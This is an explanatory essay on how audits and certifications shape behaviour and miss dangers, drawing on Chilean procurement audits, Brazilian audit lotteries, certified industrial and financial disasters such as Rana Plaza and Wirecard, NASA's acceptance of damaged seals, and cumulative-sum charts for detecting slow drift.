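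A Chilean hospital, school or ministry can buy through an auction. It publishes its criteria in advance, and any qualified firm may bid. It can also give a supplier a direct contract, usually after a single quote, if its purchasing officer cites one of 21 permitted reasons. In 2011 and 2012, auctions accounted for about 64% of spending on the government's purchasing platform and direct contracts for 18%. Most of the rest went through standing agreements for common items such as office supplies. The government had been promoting auctions, partly because losing bidders have a reason to complain if the buyer breaks the rules.

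Public bodies that are audited tend to differ from those that are not, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers avoided this problem by using a secret scoring system. Each year the Comptroller gave public bodies an "importance score", based on features such as budget, assets and number of staff. It divided the range of scores within each of its own departments into three equal bands. Among bodies it considered medium risk, more than half of the total, the band influenced the chance of an audit.

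The public bodies did not know the score existed, and its weights changed every year, so none could arrange to land just below a cutoff. Bodies just above a cutoff were therefore much like those just below it, except that they were more likely to be audited. Economists call a comparison of these two groups a regression discontinuity design.

Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of an audit by about 16 to 19 percentage points. It also cut the share of spending through auctions by 6.9 to 8.9 points and raised the share of direct contracts by 6.1 to 7.7 points, depending on the method of calculation. The auditors examined contracts from the previous three years, but the shift appeared in new purchases, which officers made as they learned what the auditors looked for.

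Officers justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies. An outsider can rarely prove afterwards that a purchase was not urgent, and an officer can make almost any purchase urgent by delaying it long enough. The increase in direct contracts surprised the Comptroller's leaders, who had assumed that audits would, if anything, encourage auctions.

The auctions that disappeared were mainly those with more than three bidders, and all of the growth in direct contracts came from those that required only one quote. Firms that had not recently sold to a particular public body won about 17% of its purchases before the change, and that share fell by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points. Large firms and firms from other regions also won a smaller share. Prices seem to have risen by 10 to 15%, but this estimate is only suggestive. It covers only goods sold in clear units, such as litres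 or kilograms, which made up about 2% of spending, and among those only the products where the move away from auctions had been largest.

To find out why officers had turned away from auctions, the researchers asked the Comptroller to carry out extra audits in 2015, in which auditors recorded every check they made on 105 contracts at 18 public bodies. The audit protocol, unchanged since the original audits, contained 53 checks specific to auctions and between four and seven specific to direct contracts. If an officer had a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, the auction checks would find 1.06 mistakes on average, and the direct contract checks between 0.08 and 0.14.

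Other checks, such as whether goods arrived on time, applied to both procedures, so the real gap was smaller. Auditors made almost 51 checks on an auction and about 19 on a direct contract, a ratio of 2.7. They found about 4.5 infractions in each auction and 1.8 in each direct contract, or roughly one for every eleven checks in both cases. The extra infractions in auctions therefore appear to come from auditors having more to check, rather than from officers running auctions more carelessly. Auctions led to a formal investigation 24% of the time, compared with 12% for direct contracts.

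The gap barely changed when the researchers accounted for contract size and product type, which suggests it did not arise simply because complicated purchases might attract both an auction and more checks. About 90% of the gap arose while officers were choosing a supplier, the stage at which the two procedures differ most.

In a later survey, fewer than a fifth of procurement officers thought that an infraction was very likely to bring dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties. But 66% thought a reprimand from a supervisor very likely, and 73% rated the overall consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. These figures are rough, because only 27% of the officers contacted replied, about ten years after the original audits. The median officer reported spending five hours on an audit, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that audits left officers too busy to organise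 auctions.

Power's theory implies that audits should lead to more records, but these officers moved money to the procedure that generated fewer. The two responses are compatible because a record protects the person who made it only if the auditor is unlikely to find a mistake in it, and 51 checks leave a lot of room for mistakes.

The study gives good grounds for believing that audits pushed spending out of auctions at medium-risk bodies near a cutoff, but little idea of how far a single audit pushed it. Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of an audit by less than a fifth, so estimating the effect of an audit itself means dividing the change in spending by that small number. The result is a shift out of auctions of 38 to 49 percentage points, which even Gerardino and colleagues think looks large. The estimate is also unreliable because the cutoff predicts audits only weakly. The F-statistic,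 a standard measure of predictive strength, was between 5.3 and 6.9, while a dependable estimate would need about 16.4.

The effect grew during the year of the audit and had fallen by about half in the year after, although officers who had learned something true about the audit protocol might be expected to keep acting on it. The researchers suggest that the comparison group caught up, because the Comptroller audited many of those bodies the following year and because officers talk to each other. In the survey, 80% said they learned about audits from other public bodies. Staff who had been through an audit may also have left, or may have expected the protocol to change. If the comparison group did catch up, the measured gap between the two groups shrank even though the distortion was spreading.

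Gerardino and colleagues propose remedies that would make an auction no riskier for the officer than a direct contract. Auditors could check a random sample of the steps in each auction, so that both procedures faced a similar number of checks, though they might then find fewer mistakes overall. They could spend more time checking whether the reason given for a direct contract was valid, which is the most important question about it. The Comptroller could audit heavy users of direct contracts more often, or reduce the penalties for small errors in an auction and increase them for unnecessary direct contracts. After seeing the findings, the Comptroller changed how often it audited direct contracts or the bodies that relied on them.

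All of these depend on someone noticing that officials can choose between procedures. The researchers think the same thing could happen to medical staff who choose between a short procedure and a more complex one. If a hospital's auditor checked forty items for a full clean and five for a quick clean between patients, a conscientious manager who wanted a good report would have a reason to schedule more quick cleans.

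### Displacement to places and conduct that nobody checks

The Chilean officers changed how they bought things, but an audit can also shift misconduct to areas the auditors do not examine. In Olken's study of road projects in Java, the audited projects lost less money to theft but gave more jobs to officials' relatives. A study by Dean Yang found that when customs officers in the Philippines cracked down on one method of avoiding import duties, importers switched to others. He could not rule out that total avoidance stayed the same.

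Brazil's lottery audits, which earlier researchers had credited with reducing corruption, may have moved some of it to other towns. Lichand and Fernandes (2019) re-examined the audits in *The Dark Side of the Contract*. They reasoned that if officials in an audited town became cautious about buying, suppliers would look for business elsewhere, possibly with the same corrupt habits. Comparing audited with unaudited towns would then overstate the audits' effect, because some of the corruption would have moved into the unaudited group.

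The study mainly used contract records from 644 municipalities in the state of São Paulo between 2011 and 2015. It compared contracts in which neither the town nor the supplier had experienced an audit with contracts in which only the town had, and with contracts in which only the supplier had, through its work in another town. Where only the town had experienced an audit, spending was as much as 29% lower, and over-invoicing (invoices above the planned amount) was at least 29% less likely. Where only the supplier had, spending was as much as 23% higher, and over-invoicing was at least 47% more likely.

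These effects nearly cancelled out. In a calculation that ignored the movement of suppliers, past audits appeared to make over-invoicing about 6% less likely for purchases paid for by federal and state transfers. When Lichand and Fernandes accounted for that movement, the estimate became an increase of 0.65%.

They also looked at health services, using audit reports on federal health money from 2003 to 2007. After an audit within 75 kilometres in the previous year, spending fell by as much as 35% more in programmes that required a lot of purchasing than in those that did not. Immunisation coverage and hospital beds per person declined, and preventable deaths increased. Auditors also recorded more problems such as long queues and complaints about the quality of care. An official can avoid an auditor's questions about invoices by buying nothing, even when patients need vaccines and beds.

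Lichand and Fernandes give two reasons why officials might spend less. Corrupt officials may have lost the private gains that made purchases worth organising, and honest ones may have feared that an auditor would mistake a procedural error for corruption. A separate lottery that assigned some municipalities to training in public management helps distinguish these explanations. In new contracts, trained officials made fewer invoicing and billing mistakes without spending less, which suggests that fear of mistakes was part of the problem. But after audits, over-invoicing rose in existing contracts, especially among trained officials, some of whom may have learned which contracts an auditor was less likely to question.

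This is a working paper, and its conclusions are less secure than the Chilean ones. An invoice above the planned amount may reflect theft or an honest rise in costs. Because the lottery randomly selected towns rather than suppliers, a firm with contracts in many towns is also more likely to have met an auditor. Comparisons between suppliers must therefore account for differences in size and reach. The health results avoid this second problem because they do not depend on tracking suppliers.

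Most of the punishment in the Brazilian programme fell on officials, while suppliers could move on and sell to other towns. Lichand and Fernandes suggest punishing suppliers too, helping purchasing staff with the more complicated rules, and auditing the services a town provides as well as the procedures it follows. Officials would then have to explain why their town had stopped buying vaccines, even if every invoice it had paid was in order.

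## What had been certified before well-known failures?

When a factory burns or a company collapses, an outside auditor has often recently approved it. Five such cases have official records detailed enough to compare what the auditor had to judge with what later went wrong. They are a garment factory fire in Karachi in 2012, the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh in 2013, years of poor care at Stafford Hospital in England, the failure of a Brazilian mining dam in 2019 and the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in 2020.

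An audit can fail to prevent a disaster because the danger lies outside its scope. Even when the danger is within scope, the auditor may rely on false evidence or give in to pressure. Sometimes someone sees the danger but nobody acts on it. Most of the five cases involve more than one of these failures.

### A danger outside the scope

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building that housed five garment factories. In June 2012 the German company TÜV Rheinland did a social audit of one of them, Phantom Apparel, which was on a single floor. A social audit checks a workplace against a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages, hours and safety. Rana Plaza collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people.

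In 2016, survivors and campaign groups complained about TÜV Rheinland to Germany's National Contact Point, a government office that hears disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies (Human Rights Watch, 2018). The company's own account, *Bangladesh* (2018), reports that the office ruled out joint responsibility because the audit had not covered the building's supporting structure. ECCHR, a human rights group critical of the audit, allows in *More for show than safety* that the structure may have been outside the auditors' task, but asks why their report then described the quality of the construction as good. A passing remark like that could reassure a European buyer about something the auditors had not been told to examine.

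The complaint also alleged that the auditors had missed child labour and violations of workers' freedom of association. Social audits ordinarily cover both, so the audits at Rana Plaza may also have failed within their scope, although neither problem caused the building to collapse.

It was probably normal at the time for audits to leave out a building's structure. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes the checklist of another large auditing company, which shared its records on condition of anonymity. The health and safety section had seven items on emergency preparedness, five on fire, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor. None of these covered whether the building was structurally sound. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* argues that decisions about scope tend to be seen as technical details of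 audit design. A brand that orders a standard social audit may never notice that someone decided to exclude the building's structure.

### Dangers the auditor was supposed to find

A fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers on 11 September 2012. Less than a month earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that the standard covers nine areas, including health and safety, so whether workers could escape a fire was within its scope.

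*Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, summarises a federal report on the building, which had no fire alarms. The two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairways.

In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, RINA said that the factory met the standard when its auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. The exits could have been locked after the visit, but the building's design is less likely to have changed. The Express Tribune's *Baldia factory fire* reports that a Pakistani tribunal criticised the architects for not providing emergency exits. The tribunal also blamed the owners for crowding in machines, and officials of the labour and civil defence departments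 for negligence.

No one has publicly established how the auditors came to pass the building. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) described SA8000 certification as an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documents. An auditor working that way might read a fire plan without trying the doors, but it is a guess that this happened here. Italy's National Contact Point took up a complaint against RINA and arranged mediation. According to the OECD, the complainants signed the resulting settlement but RINA refused. The Contact Point could then only make recommendations, including one for a humanitarian gesture towards the victims' families that would imply no liability. RINA also refused to let it publish the conciliator's report, according to its final statement (Italy National Contact Point, 2020).

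Pakistan's courts spent years trying to establish who or what had started the fire. The tribunal blamed a short circuit, but a later court sentenced two men to death for arson. In June 2026 the Supreme Court acquitted them, giving them the benefit of the doubt, as Dawn reported. The cause makes little difference to the audit, because workers need an open exit in any fire.

At Brumadinho in Brazil, the mining company Vale stored waste from an iron-ore mine behind an 85-metre-high dam. TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, certified the dam as stable in September 2018. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people. About three-quarters of the waste poured out in less than five minutes, according to BTW Media.

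The certificate was specifically about stability. Engineers usually express stability as a factor of safety, the strength of a structure divided by the load on it, so a value of 1 means the structure is about to fail. According to BTW Media, the analyses behind the declaration contained marginal factors of safety and depended on the choice of method. The signed declaration gave only a pass, so a reader could not tell whether the margin was comfortable or thin.

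There is serious but disputed evidence of pressure on the auditor. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*, a chronology from a Swiss campaign group, gives the Brazilian authorities' account. Vale had hired another firm, Tractebel, for the September certificate, but its inspectors refused to approve the dam. Vale then went back to TÜV SÜD, which had signed off a more detailed audit in June. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports a further allegation that TÜV SÜD's staff saw that the dam fell short and switched to a faulty method of calculation instead of refusing to certify it. If these accounts are right, Vale replaced a strict auditor with a lenient one, as the Gujarat plants could do before the reform.

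In February 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged both companies with environmental crimes and sixteen executives with aggravated homicide. The prosecutors say senior people at both firms knew the dam was unsafe, which the companies deny, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV Süd, Vale criminal lawsuit re Brumadinho dam collapse filed in Brazil*. Prosecutors in Munich said in May 2026 that they expected to finish their investigation by early 2027, about eight years after the disaster.

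Even an honest calculation might have understated the risk. Vale's lawyers engaged a panel of experts, which reported in December 2019. One of the experts, Robertson, told reporters that Vale knew the water level in the dam was high but knew less about how iron in the waste had bonded the material together and made it potentially very brittle. He compared the dam to a bridge that rusts over time, except that engineers cannot easily take samples from inside a dam (Claims Journal, 2019).

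Wirecard is the simplest of the five to classify. The company collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash did not exist. One of the first things readers expect an auditor to check is whether a company has the money it claims. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that the accounting firm EY failed for several years to request crucial account information from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums. Asking the bank directly is a simple way to check what the client has supplied. The judge in the criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive said that if EY had acted differently, the affair would have come out more than a year earlier.

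Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018 and took action against EY and five auditors. It ended proceedings against seven more because they had given up their licences. EY was fined €500,000 and banned for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, though it could renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. PYMNTS reported that EY did not accept the findings but said it would not challenge the decision in court.

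### Warnings that led to nothing

In early 2008 Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, became a foundation trust, a status that gave English hospitals more control over their own money. Meanwhile, its patients were going without help to eat and drink, and some lay in soiled sheets. The Healthcare Commission, then the inspector of clinical quality, investigated because of concerns about death rates and standards of care. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry, the first of two chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, records that the Commission published a highly critical report in March 2009.

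Full Fact's *First, do no harm* explains that the Healthcare Commission had assessed the clinical side of the trust's application, while a regulator called Monitor had assessed its finances. The hospital also rated itself in several areas, and its managers had little reason to report failings that could lead to the application being rejected.

According to the Health Foundation, a health charity, Francis's second report described warning signs that the wider system had missed, although the regional health authority, the Department of Health and Monitor had all scrutinised the trust. The report also suggested that senior managers had put finance ahead of care in their effort to win foundation status. Foundation status was a bad indicator of how patients were doing and, if the report is right, the effort to win it was also one reason their care got worse.

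Rana Plaza also had a warning, though not from an auditor. Cracks opened in the building the day before it fell, and an engineer who inspected it said it was unsafe. A bank on the lower floors sent its staff home, but factory managers called their workers back the next morning. At Brumadinho, according to Robertson, Vale was already acting on the high water level, but the water was falling only slowly.

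### How much does wrong placement explain?

Audits often settle on what is easy to check, but at Ali Enterprises, Brumadinho and Wirecard, the auditor's task included the thing that failed. Rana Plaza is the only clear case of a disaster caused by a danger that no auditor had to examine. Mid Staffordshire is a partial case, because Monitor looked mainly at finances, but another body was responsible for clinical quality.

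The explanation becomes too broad if placement also covers where in a process and when an auditor checks. It would then fit EY, which looked at what Wirecard supplied instead of going to the bank, and RINA, whose auditors came two months too early if its account is right. But it would also fit every other failed audit, since with hindsight there is always some other place or day at which a check would have worked.

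A stricter test is whether the same auditor, with the same client and incentives, would have refused the certificate if told to check something else. At Rana Plaza the auditor probably would have, if the team had included an engineer. At Wirecard the instructions were already adequate, and the regulator complained that the auditors had not done their duty. If the Brazilian prosecutors are right about Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD's staff already had the worrying result, so checking something else would not have helped. For Ali Enterprises, the answer depends on what the auditors did inside the building, which remains unknown.

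Wrong placement therefore clearly explains one of the five cases and may partly explain another. Weak or compromised evidence explains at least as many. The two can work together, since an auditor under commercial pressure can more easily be lenient when the criterion lets them check documents instead of the doors.

### What a pass tells the reader

An audit's scope affects which defects it finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 factories have a serious structural defect, and an audit that looks for such defects catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the sound buildings.

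Of the 50 defective factories, the auditors catch 40 and pass 10. Of the 950 sound ones, they wrongly flag 95 and pass 855. So 865 factories pass, of which 10 are defective, and a pass lowers the risk from 5% to about 1.2%. In general, if *p* is the share of factories with a defect, *s* the share of defects that the audit catches and *f* the share of sound buildings that it wrongly flags, the risk that remains after a pass is

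*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

An audit that doesn't cover the structure fails no building on structural grounds, defective or sound, so *s* and *f* are both zero and the risk stays at 5%. Being strict about other things doesn't change this. If the auditors fail 30% of all factories over their toilets, and bad toilets are equally common in sound and defective buildings, then *s* and *f* are both 0.3 and the formula again gives 5%. Repeating the toilet audit the following year wouldn't change the risk either. In practice, careful owners may look after both toilets and columns, in which case a pass would lower the structural risk a little.

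Pressure from clients can remove most, but not all, of the benefit of inspecting a factory's structure. If auditors who inspect the structure drop half of their adverse findings to please clients, 30 defective factories pass along with about 903 sound ones, so a factory that passes has a 3.2% chance of being defective.

A buyer who sees only the word "certified" cannot tell which of these audits took place. Even critics of the industry can misread a pass. The Clean Clothes Campaign lists Rana Plaza among the factories that auditors had assessed and declared safe, but the factory's social audit had a much narrower scope than that implies.

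The calculation also shows why a disaster at a certified factory is, on its own, weak evidence against the audit. Among 10,000 factories that had passed the good audit, about 116 would still have a structural defect. One of these could collapse even though the audit had cut the risk by more than three-quarters.

### Studies that count the successes too

Hood and colleagues' objection to Power's examples also applies to these five cases, because certified dams that don't fail are not the subject of inquiries. Measuring the value of certificates requires a count of all certified institutions and something to compare them with.

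*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) covered more than four million admissions of patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 had private accreditation. American hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, can either pay a private organisation to accredit them or have a state agency inspect them. "Accreditation" here means the approval of a hospital, which is closer to what the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls certification.

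Among patients treated for 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% at accredited hospitals died within thirty days, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected ones. The researchers used a strict significance threshold because they were comparing several outcomes, and this difference did not meet it. For six kinds of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had a slightly lower readmission rate for the medical conditions (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated them slightly lower (3.2 stars out of five against 3.4).

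These results suggest that a patient learns little from knowing that a private body, rather than the state, inspected a hospital. They do not show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in the study was inspected by someone. The comparison was also not randomized. State-inspected hospitals were more often small and rural, and although Lam and colleagues adjusted for that, other differences may remain. They suggest the gap may be small because inspectors still look mostly at a hospital's facilities and procedures and less at whether its patients recover.

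Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that accreditation cannot improve every aspect of quality and that researchers should judge it by the outcomes it is designed to improve. This is a reasonable defence of the accreditors, who should not be blamed for what they never set out to change. It is less help to patients, who see a general mark of approval and want to know their chance of surviving a hospital stay.

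Other research is more favourable to accreditation. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit, five reported no benefit and none reported overall harm. But the favourable results on mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and some of them compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards to hospitals that complied poorly. Well-run hospitals may comply better and also have fewer deaths, without compliance causing the difference. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 comparison of two American accreditors, found a significant difference in one of 24 outcomes, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold.

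Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 social audits of 5,819 suppliers in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams, which the auditing company had assembled mainly by language and availability. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams with more training and teams with at least one woman reported more violations. Auditors reported only slightly more on unannounced visits than on announced ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

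These effects are real but modest. When the payer changes, the average report lists about 0.6 fewer violations, which is far from the wholesale fabrication found in Gujarat. The comparison is loose, though, because nobody back-checked these audits, and the records would not show a locked door that every team missed. The count also treats a blocked exit and an unmarked aisle alike, so the missing violations could be trivial or deadly. The study is good evidence that the choice of auditor affects what a report contains, but it cannot show how many factories were dangerous after they passed.

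Repeat audits also found fewer violations, with a factory's fourth audit finding 2.8 fewer than its first. Factories may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them, and the records cannot show which.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Engineers inspected each factory for dangers that social audits had left out, in its structure, wiring and fire protection, and the Accord published their reports with a plan for repairs. As Short and colleagues note, the agreement was legally binding and committed the brands to spending hundreds of millions of dollars on improvements. Brands had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make repairs, and the unions could take a brand that broke its promises to arbitration, as they did with two brands in 2016.

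By October 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and listed more than 80,000 hazards. Some buildings were so weak that work had to stop at once. When the first agreement ended in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had dealt with well over four-fifths of the hazards from the initial inspections. Many of these factories had been through social audits for years, so the number of hazards is a rough indication of how much those audits had left unexamined.

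The Accord's record is consistent with the view that placement matters, but it cannot isolate the effect of placement. The brands simultaneously changed what inspectors looked for, who employed them, whether the public could read the results and what happened to factories that ignored them. Factories were not randomly assigned to the Accord, there was no comparison group, and other inspection programmes began in Bangladesh at about the same time. The repair figures also come from the Accord itself, and they count hazards fixed, which is only a proxy for lives saved.

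The Accord's engineers had inspected the Multifabs garment factory, but their inspections had not covered boilers when one exploded there in July 2017 and killed at least ten people.

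## Why do periodic audits miss slow change?

An auditor can check the right thing honestly and still miss a danger that grows between visits. In the hospital example, infections doubled over three years, but each year's rise was small and hard to tell from chance in a single visit. People who work in an institution may also come to see its present condition as normal, and an auditor who relies on them for information can come to see it the same way.

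### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. NASA engineers had known for years that gas sometimes eroded these rings. *System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly accept departures from expected performance until the departures seem normal.

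When engineers first found erosion in the rings, they tested them, thought they understood the cause and kept flying. The next launch went well, which seemed to prove them right. When the damage came back, a second ring still held the gas. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA then waived its requirements for the rings instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. After that, engineers could compare new damage with damage that earlier flights had survived, which made it look less alarming.

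Vaughan argues that the warnings did not look like warnings at the time. A shuttle flight with damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. Others happened so often that engineers took them to mean the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

Nobody kept the erosion secret. Before each launch, NASA held a formal four-level review in which specialists were supposed to challenge each other's risk assessments. But the reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so they ended up ratifying what the engineers had already accepted. NASA's own safety staff relied on the agency for money, could not run independent tests, and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious. An external safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently.

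In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights. At a press conference after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam, said "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that it was the cause.

Vaughan studied two disasters, so her work cannot show how often accepting a small fault ends badly. Many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and NASA was probably right to tolerate most of these anomalies. It stopped flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct. It was unclear how dangerous the O-ring and foam problems were, and the launch schedule left little time to study such problems properly.

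### Pressure toward the edge of safety

The engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gives a more general explanation of why conduct drifts toward danger. He pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers press for efficiency and staff try to save effort, and both push the work toward the safety boundary. People also vary how they do their jobs from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and people tend to keep the variations that save time or money.

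Most hazardous workplaces have several defences, so that one lapse does not cause an accident. The drawback, Rasmussen points out, is that a lapse in one defence usually has no visible effect. Suppose a hospital's cleaners start wiping each operating table once instead of twice. The antibiotics still prevent most infections, so the change looks harmless. Meanwhile the ward staff, who assume the tables are clean, become less careful about when they give the antibiotics. Each group has learned from experience that its shortcut is safe, but it is safe only while the other group does its job properly.

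Rasmussen finds this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. People in different parts of the shipping business made separate decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable, generally to save money. None of them could see how the decisions combined. An auditor who visited only one department would have had the same trouble.

Rasmussen also doubts that written rules are a good standard for judging work. Even operators of nuclear power plants modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons, and civil servants can go on strike by following every rule. An auditor who compares conduct with the rulebook will therefore find violations in safe organisations as well as dangerous ones. Rasmussen would rather identify the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it. A wider safety margin may not help for long,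 because people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns work only as long as they continue, because the pressure to save money never stops.

The model explains why drift tends to go in one direction, but not how fast. Rasmussen's evidence has the same weakness as Vaughan's because it comes largely from accidents, including the nuclear disaster at Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal. Many organisations may face these pressures and find cheaper ways of working that are safe.

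### The moving baseline

A yearly audit is most vulnerable to drift when the auditor judges each year against the one before. Suppose the hospital's auditor counts infections and accepts any rate up to 5% higher than last year's. Starting from 2 infections per 100 operations, the hospital can have 2.1 after one year and 2.205 after two. After *n* audits the permitted rate is

2 × 1.05*ⁿ*,

which comes to about 3.26 after ten. The hospital has passed every audit, yet infections have risen by 63%. (If the auditor instead used a score on which higher was better and allowed it to fall by 5% a year, it would end up 40% lower, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.) An auditor who allowed the same 5% but always measured it from the original rate would fail the hospital in the second year.

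Few people would write the first rule deliberately, but it can arise if the auditor checks only whether things have got noticeably worse since the last visit, or if last year's result becomes this year's target. Comparing the hospital with the average of its neighbours has a similar effect if all of them are getting worse together.

A fixed baseline solves this problem but does not remove the effect of chance. At the original rate, the hospital's 5,000 operations a year lead to about 100 infections. Even when nothing has changed, the count varies from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 10. A 5% rise adds five infections, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck in a single year.

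Sampling makes slow change even harder to detect. An auditor who followed up only 200 patients would expect to find four infections at the original rate and eight if the rate had doubled. But even at the doubled rate, about one sample in ten would contain four infections or fewer, and the auditor would see nothing wrong.

### Charts that add up small changes

The American statistician Walter Shewhart devised the control chart, a simple way to separate ordinary variation from signs of trouble. The chart shows results in the order they occur, around a central line that marks the average. Mohammed and colleagues explain in *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* that he recommended limits three standard deviations above and below that line. A result outside the limits, or an unusual pattern within them, suggests that something specific has changed.

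Limits this wide keep false alarms rare. If nothing has changed and the results follow a normal distribution, about one sample in 370 falls outside the limits. But the chart is slow to detect small changes. Suppose the average rises by half a standard deviation and stays there. A result must now be two and a half standard deviations above the new average to cross the upper limit. The chance of any one result crossing either limit is about 0.64%, so the average wait for an alarm is 1 / 0.0064, or roughly 155 samples.

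Someone using only the limits judges each result by itself and then ignores it. A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total instead. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formula for detecting a rise as

*Cᵢ* = max(0, *Cᵢ*₋₁ + *yᵢ* − *k*),

where *yᵢ* is how far the latest result lies above the original average, in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The user normally sets *k* to half the size of the shift they want to catch quickly, and the chart gives an alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold, *h*. With *k* at 0.5, three results of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 take the total from zero to 0.7, then 1.1, then 1.7. None of these results would look unusual on a control chart. Good results bring the total down, but never below zero, so a hospital cannot build up credit in good years to offset bad ones later.

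Figures from JMP, a maker of statistical software, compare how many samples the two charts need on average before an alarm, with *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5:

| Lasting shift in the average (standard deviations) | Control chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

The cumulative-sum chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the control chart, and gives fewer false alarms. If the hospital plotted its infections every month, this shift would be a rise from 2 infections per 100 operations to about 2.3. The control chart would take around 13 years to detect it, and the cumulative-sum chart a little over three.

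The advantage comes more from combining evidence than from checking often. A control chart of yearly totals would detect the same rise in roughly ten years, slightly sooner than the monthly one, because each total combines twelve months of evidence. But an auditor who takes a small sample each year and never combines it with earlier ones loses most of this advantage.

These figures assume that the user knows the true average and spread from the start, and that the change happens all at once. Real drift is usually more gradual, as it often is in the data feeding an AI model. The user also has to keep the central line fixed. If the hospital recalculates the average each year from its latest results, the baseline moves again.

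### Bristol and Harold Shipman

Statisticians have tried such methods retrospectively on two British medical scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, was convicted in 2000 of murdering fifteen of his patients. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) used the death records to find out when a running test would have raised an alarm.

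Their method weighs two explanations as each new result arrives, one in which the death rate is what it should be and another in which it is higher by a specified amount. It also allows for some patients being more likely to die than others. *Debate*, a discussion of how to monitor surgeons, gives the scores for a closely related cumulative-sum chart. If *p* is a patient's expected risk of death and *R* is the increase in the odds of death that the chart is meant to detect, a death adds

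ln[*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)]

to the total, and a survival adds ln[1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)], which is negative. Suppose *R* is 2, meaning that the odds of death have doubled. If a patient with a 10% risk dies, the total rises by 0.60, and if they survive it falls by 0.10. For a patient with a 50% risk, a death adds only 0.29 and a survival subtracts 0.41. A surgeon who takes difficult cases is therefore not penalised for it, as long as the estimates of risk are right.

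Spiegelhalter and colleagues, whose data on Bristol run to 1995, found that the test could have raised an alarm there once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register came out. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and on whom they compared him with. The test raised no alarm about a team of heart surgeons in London, which is some evidence that it does not raise alarms everywhere.

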